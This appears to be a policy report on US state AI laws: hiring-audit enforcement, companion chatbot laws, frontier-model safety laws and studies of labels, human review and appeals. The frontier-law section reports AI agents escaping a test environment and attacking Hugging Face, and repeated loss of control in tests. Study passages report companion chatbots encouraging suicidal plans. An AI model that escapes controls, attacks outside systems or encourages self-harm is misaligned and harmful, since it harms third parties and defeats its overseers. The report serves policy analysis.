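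*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports only two real complaints in two years. The figure is second-hand but plausible, because a rejected applicant would have to learn that a program had scored her, suspect that the law covered it, and then get her complaint through the helpline. By contrast, Floridians sent their attorney general more than 2,000 complaints and inquiries about data privacy in eighteen months.

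In the comptroller's most telling test, staff rechecked 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem among these companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. These companies had all made some effort to comply. The test did not cover employers that posted no audit, where the most serious violations may be.

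The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because, under this law, outsiders can't tell an employer that hides its audit from one that doesn't need an audit. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and yearly checks that employers have renewed their audits. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

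Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The comptroller's interpretation is probably the safer one, since the department needs no special power to read a company's website. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that carries out these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their main figures match DLA Piper's.

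The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that he had spent his first ten months building up enforcement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws.

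All this makes the department more likely to look for violations than it was in 2025, and it may have dropped its earlier refusal. But Levine's most prominent work so far has been on prices and subscriptions, and the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144.

### What public agencies learn from vendors

New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools each year under a separate law, Local Law 35. According to City & State (2026), the state comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report on themselves, and the city's technology office replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or only that they are using more AI. Even a complete list can reveal little. In the federal inventory, for example, the Justice Department listed the key risks of its systems as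 "None".

Agencies also depend on what vendors tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The form is nominally voluntary, but vendors generally have to complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition keeps a public register of completed forms. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 of them and interviewed 19 people from vendors and agencies.

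Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for this. Twenty-two forms contained little or no useful information about training data, such as a statement that the vendor had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. A housing department checking whether a chatbot gave tenants correct advice could learn from one form that the product was 90 per cent accurate in internal tests, but not which questions the vendor had asked it.

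The public register may be part of the problem. Vendors knew that potential customers would read the forms, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". They also worried about competitors and legal risk. The coalition checks that forms are complete but not that they are accurate. Some officials still found the forms helpful for starting a conversation, and one recalled that a vendor had been more open because it "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders, which makes their criticism more credible. But the study covers only vendors that filled in the form, so it cannot show how many refused.

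### Which features go with compliance

A law that avoided New York City's mistakes would make a useful comparison, but good evidence is lacking. Colorado imposes testing duties on insurers, and Illinois has required employers to give notices since January 2026, but no study appears to have measured compliance with either. The case for each of the following features therefore rests mostly on what went wrong where it was missing.

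The best-supported change is to define the law's scope clearly and stop employers from deciding for themselves that they are exempt. The 23 employers that considered themselves outside the law were using that discretion, though the count doesn't measure how many were wrong. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Both supermarkets in Queens would then need an audit. The law would also cover some harmless programs, and small employers would have to pay for audits of software that barely affects their decisions.

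Scope matters less when outsiders can observe the conduct directly. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as a machine, so Florida's notice rule would have been much easier to check than Local Law 144.

The comptroller and the department also reviewed the same 32 companies and reached very different results, which is good evidence that a regulator misses violations if it doesn't look for them properly. A more active regulator would probably raise compliance, since employers have had little reason to fear a penalty, but nobody has counted audits before and after a crackdown. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators run full tests on a small random sample of audited systems. An employer would then face some risk even if no applicant complained.

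A public register would make audits easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues needed six people and hundreds of hours to find 44 reports, and some employers had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. It is unknown whether a register would persuade more employers to comply, and the FactSheets suggest that it could fill with vague documents unless somebody checks them. The register would help more if employers that use hiring software but consider it exempt also had to register and give their reasons. The department could then check those claims instead of guessing why a website contains no audit.

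None of these features removes an employer's fear that its own audit will be used against it. If a legislature barred plaintiffs from using published audits as evidence, more employers would probably publish them. But the rejected cashier would lose what may be her best evidence, so the state itself would have to be willing to act on bad results.

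## Whether developers changed their products because of state law

Outsiders can see changes to a chatbot more easily than they can see how an employer uses a hiring tool. The largest chatbot companies changed their products for teenagers in 2025 and early 2026. But they announced the biggest changes before the state laws took effect, and the laws did not require those changes. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and the publicity around them, probably influenced the companies more than the laws did, though the prospect of regulation may have contributed.

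### What the enacted laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human.

California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. The table compares both laws with Florida's failed charter. Its sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and, for New York's penalties, Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

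| Duty | New York (in force) | California SB 243 (in force) | Florida SB 482 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the bot is not human | All users, at the start, at most once a day | Known minors, and anyone if the bot would mislead a reasonable person | All users, at the start |
| Reminders | All users, every three hours | Known minors, every three hours, with advice to take a break | All users, every hour |
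| Suicide and self-harm | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Prevent such content, refer the user to crisis services, and publish the protocol | Alert the parent of a minor |
| Parental consent and controls | None | None | Required for minors' companion accounts |
| Sale of chat logs | Not covered | Not covered | Barred unless the company removes identifying details |
| Who can act | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured users; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state; up to $50,000 per violation. Minors; up to $10,000 |

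*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a paper from November 2025, finds it unclear how effective a company's safeguards must be to comply with California's law. A company with a poor protocol could argue that it had at least maintained one.

In 2026 legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September twelve states had companion chatbot laws, by the count of Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine start in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol, but several go further:

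- Washington requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. Washington and Oregon also let users sue, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes.
- Oregon requires "additional intervention", based on clinical practice, for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.
- Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, though Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexual material.
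- Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot if they could foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

California has already strengthened its own law. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", which adds age verification, risk assessments and independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An earlier draft of SB 243 included regular third-party audits, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the enacted version left them out.

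Companies can also respond to a proposed law by changing the law instead of the product. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described similar bills in several states that would let a company evade the protections for a user who was probably a minor but had never told the company so. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the same provisions because it feared they would force companies to verify ages or collect too much data. Both complaints are reasonable. If a duty depends on a company knowing that a user is a minor, the company has a reason not to find out, but finding out means collecting information about every user.

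### A timeline of changes and possible causes

The date of a product change, its content, and the places where it applied help to show whether a law caused it. The table covers the dates.

| Date | Possible cause | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death | Character.AI announces stronger safeguards for minors and a notice after an hour's use |
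| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 243 | |
| May 2025 | New York enacts its companion law | |
| 25–26 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies; Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI; *The New York Times* reports on his death | OpenAI promises parental controls |
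| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into companion chatbots | |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the U.S. Senate | OpenAI announces that it will predict users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 243 awaits the governor's signature | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 | |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Two U.S. senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces that it will close open-ended chat to under-18s |
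| 5 November 2025 | New York's law takes effect | |
| 25 November 2025 | | Character.AI's deadline for closing open-ended chat to under-18s |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | |
| 20 January 2026 | | OpenAI starts to roll out age prediction |

A week before New York's law took effect, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat to minors, citing recent news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats affect teenagers. A New York penalty can't have been the cause, because the law wasn't yet in force. Fear of future penalties could have been, since companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect.

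The content of the change is better evidence, because neither New York's law nor California's required Character.AI to exclude minors. The company could have kept its teenage users and sent them a reminder every three hours. The change looks much more like a response to the lawsuits and to the bill that two senators had introduced the day before. But California's SB 243 did expose the company to possible claims of $1,000 per violation from each teenage user, which may have made teenagers less worth keeping as users.

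On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it later added. Its post that day said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had led it to describe its plans sooner than intended. That explanation closely fits pressure from the lawsuit and press coverage, though it also suggests that some of the work was already under way. SB 243 doesn't require parental controls, so it is a poor explanation for them.

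OpenAI began predicting users' ages 19 days after SB 243 took effect, but it had announced the plan four months earlier, before Newsom signed the bill. The timing therefore does not show that the law caused the change. When OpenAI announced the plan, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Age prediction also added to OpenAI's legal burden, because several of SB 243's duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, and a company that predicts ages will probably know of more.

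The lawsuits, the press coverage, the attorneys general's letter and the FTC's inquiry came within about two weeks of one another, so the timeline can't separate their effects. It also can't show what the companies would have done if no state had been considering a law. It does rule out the explanation that the companies changed their products to comply with a law already in effect.

Character.AI's earlier changes are another reason not to assume that state law led to the safeguards. By late 2024 the app already directed some users to a suicide hotline and displayed a disclaimer that its characters were not real people. Someone who first tested the app in January 2026 would have found much of what SB 243 required and might have credited the law with safeguards that were more than a year old.

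### Nationwide changes and their limits

Both companies made these changes beyond New York and California. OpenAI offered parental controls to ChatGPT users generally and rolled out age prediction internationally, with a delay in the European Union. A nationwide change could come from a state law, a lawsuit or the company's own judgement, whereas the employer that stopped using automated hiring tools only for jobs in New York City almost certainly had a local reason.

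Nationwide product changes also protect people in states whose charters failed. If the 15-year-old in Tampa had been talking to her chatbot boyfriend on Character.AI, and the company knew her age, she should have lost access to those conversations by late November 2025, before Florida's Senate had voted on the state's charter. Her father might then have had less need for new rights, although he would not have gained any.

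He could not rely on the protection to last, however. Character.AI's owner later went bankrupt, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. They warned that the limits on minors were incomplete, that nothing required the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This is the best argument for putting a voluntary safeguard into law even when the leading company has already adopted it.

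The bankruptcy also exposed a gap in the enacted laws. The company planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), which announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. SB 243 has no rule about selling conversations, though Florida's charter included one. The attorneys general would have had a firmer basis for objecting if more states had enacted similar charters.

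### Tests of what chatbots do

No published study appears to have systematically tested whether companion chatbots comply with New York's or California's law. Three studies from 2026 tested related behaviour, and two covered the duty to refer people in crisis to outside help.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The simulated user began by expressing a wish to die, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7 per cent of them did so in the first reply. Almost all the first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

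The simulated user then refused the help, up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01, although the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

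A single referral could satisfy SB 243, which requires a company to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts but not to try again if the user refuses. Oregon's law will require more from 2027. The gap between the first reply and the later ones suggests that companies have concentrated on what regulators and safety tests measure. But Nepal and colleagues have no data from before the laws, so they can't show whether the laws contributed to the gap.

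They also accessed the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and filters that a company adds to its consumer app. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public products instead, and their results for companion apps were far worse. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, used a language model to play six troubled people, each in two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it. Each of these 12 characters had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for a total of 960 conversations. The chatbots were three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general-purpose assistants. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the replies.

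The study's measure of crisis referrals was 5.4 per cent for the companion apps and 82.9 per cent for the general assistants. The table gives the share of each chatbot's conversations that were highly harmful, meaning that the judge flagged at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging contact with other people.

| Chatbot | Highly harmful conversations |
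|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

These figures don't prove a violation of California's SB 243, which had been in force for months when the researchers collected their data, though they would be alarming if the apps behaved the same way in California. The simulated users were Singaporean and sometimes wrote in Singlish, and a company may run different safeguards in different countries. The judge assessed the chatbot's replies, so it may have missed a pop-up outside the conversation, which would count as a referral under SB 243. A judge from OpenAI may also rate OpenAI's own chatbot more favourably. Still, these biases would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between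 5.4 and 82.9 per cent.

The notice that a bot is not human has received less attention. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five popular companion apps in Ireland and recorded designs that might manipulate users. They found 87 cases in which an app hid or delayed information or misled the user, often about what it could do. Replika, for example, keeps a "diary" that makes its character seem active while the app is closed. An app could display every notice New York requires and still keep such a diary, because the law doesn't cover the rest of the design.

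### Why a duty with a deadline leaves evidence

From 1 January 2026, SB 243 required each operator to publish details of its suicide protocol on its website. Because this requirement is specific, a researcher could have tested its effect by checking the websites of a hundred companion apps in December and again in January.

Comparing states would make the test stronger. In a made-up example, researchers open the same apps on phones in California and in Ohio, which has no companion chatbot law, and count how many identify themselves as AI:

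| | December 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Ohio | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

Something other than the law applying there, such as publicity about lawsuits, raised the figure in Ohio. If the same influence was equally strong in California, the law accounts for the remaining 15 points of California's increase. The method fails if companies respond to California's law by changing their apps everywhere, because both figures would then rise to 80 per cent and the law would seem to have had no effect. In that case, the researchers would need to look for details that match the statute, such as a break reminder that arrives exactly every three hours and first appears in late December.

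No comparable test exists for a right that is only declared, such as the right in Oklahoma's HB 3453 to know when one is dealing with AI. If the bill had become law and half of all chatbots had then identified themselves, researchers could not have said whether the law had worked, because they would not have known which companies to count or from what date.

California's yearly reports, which start in July 2027, will give researchers some official data, but less than legislators first planned. The earlier draft would have required companies to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts. The enacted law requires the number of referrals instead. If a company detected 10,000 cases and sent 6,000 referrals, researchers would need both figures to see that 4,000 cases led to no referral. If they have only the number of referrals, a rise from one year to the next could mean better detection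 or more users in distress.

### Enforcement without the chatbot laws

No state appears to have announced a case under a companion chatbot law, though attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under older laws. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of chatbots' referrals, cites an open letter that New York's governor wrote to companion operators in November 2025.

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they mainly accuse the company of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and letting minors come to harm. Arkansas and Montana added claims under their privacy laws. The states want penalties, deletion of data, and orders that could halt tests of advanced AI until OpenAI has certain safeguards. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Kentucky's earlier chatbot lawsuit also relies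 on privacy and deceptive-practices law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

Three of the eight states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, had already passed companion chatbot laws but did not wait for them to take effect in 2027. General consumer law covers conduct that has already happened, and it applies to a company's advertising as well as its product. But a deception claim depends on what the company promised. A small companion app that never claimed to be safe would be harder to sue for deception, although a state could still call its design unfair. A specific duty to refer users to a crisis line applies regardless of what the company promised.

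### Laws on the most capable models

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models. The effects of these laws are harder to study, because outsiders can use a chatbot but can't watch a company test an unreleased model.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. As amended, the act closely follows California's law. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) gives a start date of 19 March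 2026, but the amendments agreed with the governor set it at 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly third-party audits. Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, describes the bill as enacted and gives 2028 as the first year of audits.

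The requirement to publish a framework mostly codified what the leading companies already did. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, though Engine notes that OpenAI had previously opposed similar efforts. The companies' support is consistent with the worry that the laws that pass are the ones that place little burden on companies.

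SB 53 still made it possible to penalize a company for ignoring its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute would hardly have mattered legally a year earlier. It also shows a weakness in the law, since companies write their own rules and can word them loosely. They may also promise less now that they can be fined for breaking a promise.

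In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

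The head of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident may be one reason. Loss of control qualifies on its own only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face was on computers. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether that test is met. Unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter to the case.

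One attack shows that a published framework does not guarantee careful testing, but it does not show that SB 53 had no effect, since nobody knows how many more attacks there would have been without the law. The public also can't tell yet how well companies report incidents, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

California legislators responded in December 2026 with two stricter bills, described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). AB 1 would require developers to address severe dangers before using a model, even internally, and would let the state suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. Independent reviewers would verify the figures, so outsiders could see whether a company devoted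 more computing power to safety after the law took effect.

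## Whether people are safer when companies comply

The evidence on whether people are better off when companies do what a charter demands comes from studies of individual protections. Much of it is discouraging about the rights charters list most often, though appeals and some kinds of warning do help.

### Being told that it is a machine

New York's, Oklahoma's and Florida's charters all include some right to know that AI is involved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) tested how that knowledge affects people in a live conversation. In July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. Each person rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

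| What participants were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label appeared on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout it, and almost everyone remembered it. The label had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But telling people what the chatbot was trying to do roughly halved its influence.

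Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they had been talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent knew even without the label. But this can't fully explain why labels fail. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument. Only 31 per cent of the people who saw no label thought AI had written it, while 95 per cent of those who saw an AI label believed the label. Yet the argument shifted both groups' views by almost the same amount, around 10 points. The label did describe the author as an "expert AI model", which may have sounded like a recommendation.

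Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message may not match its effect on their opinions. This casts some doubt on older studies that seemed to show that labels weaken a message. For example, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI.

Labels work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-made images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 41st. The difference makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. However, *How AI-Generated Content Shapes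 User Trust* (Liu and Lu, 2026), a study of 617 participants, found that labels made AI videos seem less authentic without directly changing how much people trusted them.

These results support labelling political advertisements that use fake footage more than labelling chatbots. Florida's charter instead required hourly labels on chatbots and left political advertisements to existing election law.

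### The hourly reminder

A companion chatbot influences people mainly through attachment rather than argument. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 German students exchanged personal answers with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The researchers told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which it was. Students who thought the partner was an AI rated their closeness to it at 3.72 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.17 among those who thought it was human, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation among students who thought the partner was an AI.

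This result gives some support for telling people at the start that they are talking to a chatbot, but only weak support for Florida's hourly notice. Kleinert and colleagues compared people who thought their partner was human with people who thought it was not, whereas most users of a companion app already know it isn't human. The result better supports a rule like Washington's, which requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. The study also excluded people with mental health problems, who are among the users legislators worry about most.

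UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that repeated reminders could do harm. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding deepens the attachment. An isolated person is then reminded that the one thing that makes them feel supported is not a person. The researchers fear that in the worst case the user might want to leave this world to join the chatbot, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message.

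The early steps of this argument are based on several studies, but the last is based on a single death, and nothing in the summary suggests that a reminder prompted that message. The paper gives a reason to test reminders before requiring them, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous.

Other researchers recommend telling users explicitly that a chatbot is not a person and has no feelings. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) gives this advice, and found that people who disclosed more to companion-style chatbots had lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) also reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. These findings are correlations, and unhappy people may confide in chatbots more. Researchers on both sides worry about isolated users but disagree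 about how reminders affect them.

Under Florida's rule, a customer asking about a parcel and a teenager describing suicidal thoughts would have received the same notice. Someone who talked to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every night would have seen about 90 notices a month. Nobody appears to have tested a schedule like that. An operator could test one fairly easily by sending hourly reminders to a random half of its adult users for a month, then comparing the two groups' loneliness, hours of use and messages about self-harm.

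Meanwhile, a legislature could keep the notice at the start, which has little downside, and let operators pause the reminders during a crisis. It could also require companion apps to disclose when they are instructed to keep users talking, since the UK experiment suggests that people become more guarded when they learn what a chatbot is for. The effect of this disclosure on attachment is unknown, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even a disclosure of intent may become less effective when people see it repeatedly.

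### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

Suppose a manager has to check the program's scores before the supermarket rejects anyone. The check protects the woman who applied to be a cashier only if the manager notices when the program is wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so a careful participant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that the group with two picks was White for high-status jobs.

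| Recommendations from a simulated AI | Chance of a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

People chose evenly without AI recommendations, but when the recommendations were biased, their choices leaned the same way. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

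The participants were recruited from an online panel, earned a flat fee and had four minutes per job, so they had little reason to resist. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. It counted nine studies in which people deferred too much to AI and four in which they did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work.

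However, a larger experiment found a problem among professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some worked alone, some used a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others used a "fair" AI that did not receive those details. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

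| Help from AI | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The AI's discrimination still affected who was chosen, because small effects on individual decisions add up. In a hypothetical case, if employers chose men over equally good women in 55 per cent of 1,000 decisions, men would get 550 jobs and women 450. No single choice would look suspicious, and the women's impact ratio of 0.82 would pass the four-fifths rule.

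Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A supermarket manager would probably also put the company first and want such guidance.

Reviewers can also be too independent of the AI. The professionals sometimes overruled the fair AI to suit their own preferences, which is one reason it didn't help more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back to their old habits. Experience doesn't always help either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters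 stopped paying attention.

A charter that requires only "human review" could therefore change very little. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they form a judgement before seeing the score, have enough time, and can overrule the program without having to justify the decision to a superior. None of the three state charters specifies any of these conditions.

### Explanations and appeals

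The reviewers in these experiments acted before anyone complained. People who appeal a decision can point out a mistake and supply new evidence, and the results of appeals look much better.

American health insurance provides the largest body of field data, because insurers have to give reasons when they refuse to pay and let patients appeal. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the government's insurance for older people. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of its insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI contributed.

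Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 were appealed, and 93 of those appeals succeeded. The other 885 refusals stood because nobody appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appeals against most of the 885 might have failed. But if only one in ten would have succeeded, about 88 people went without treatment or paid for it themselves because they didn't appeal, almost as many as the 93 who won.

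An even smaller share of refusals is overturned on appeal in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. KFF reported that people appealed about 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023 and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of those refusals, which leaves roughly four successful appeals per 1,000 refusals. People who lose can usually go to an outside reviewer, but in 2024 they did so after only 4 per cent of unsuccessful appeals, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

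A successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was careless, since a doctor may have later sent a missing document. Still, the right to appeal gets some people treatment they would otherwise have missed. It works for a minority, and patients know exactly what they were refused and often have a doctor to help, while rejected job applicants have neither advantage.

Explanations are better at exposing wrong facts than unfair rules. If the supermarket tells the cashier it rejected her for lacking till experience, and she has three years of it, she can send proof. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help, and about a fifth got something corrected after disputing it. But if the facts are right and the program gives too much weight to employment gaps, which women have more often, a true explanation gives her nothing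 to correct.

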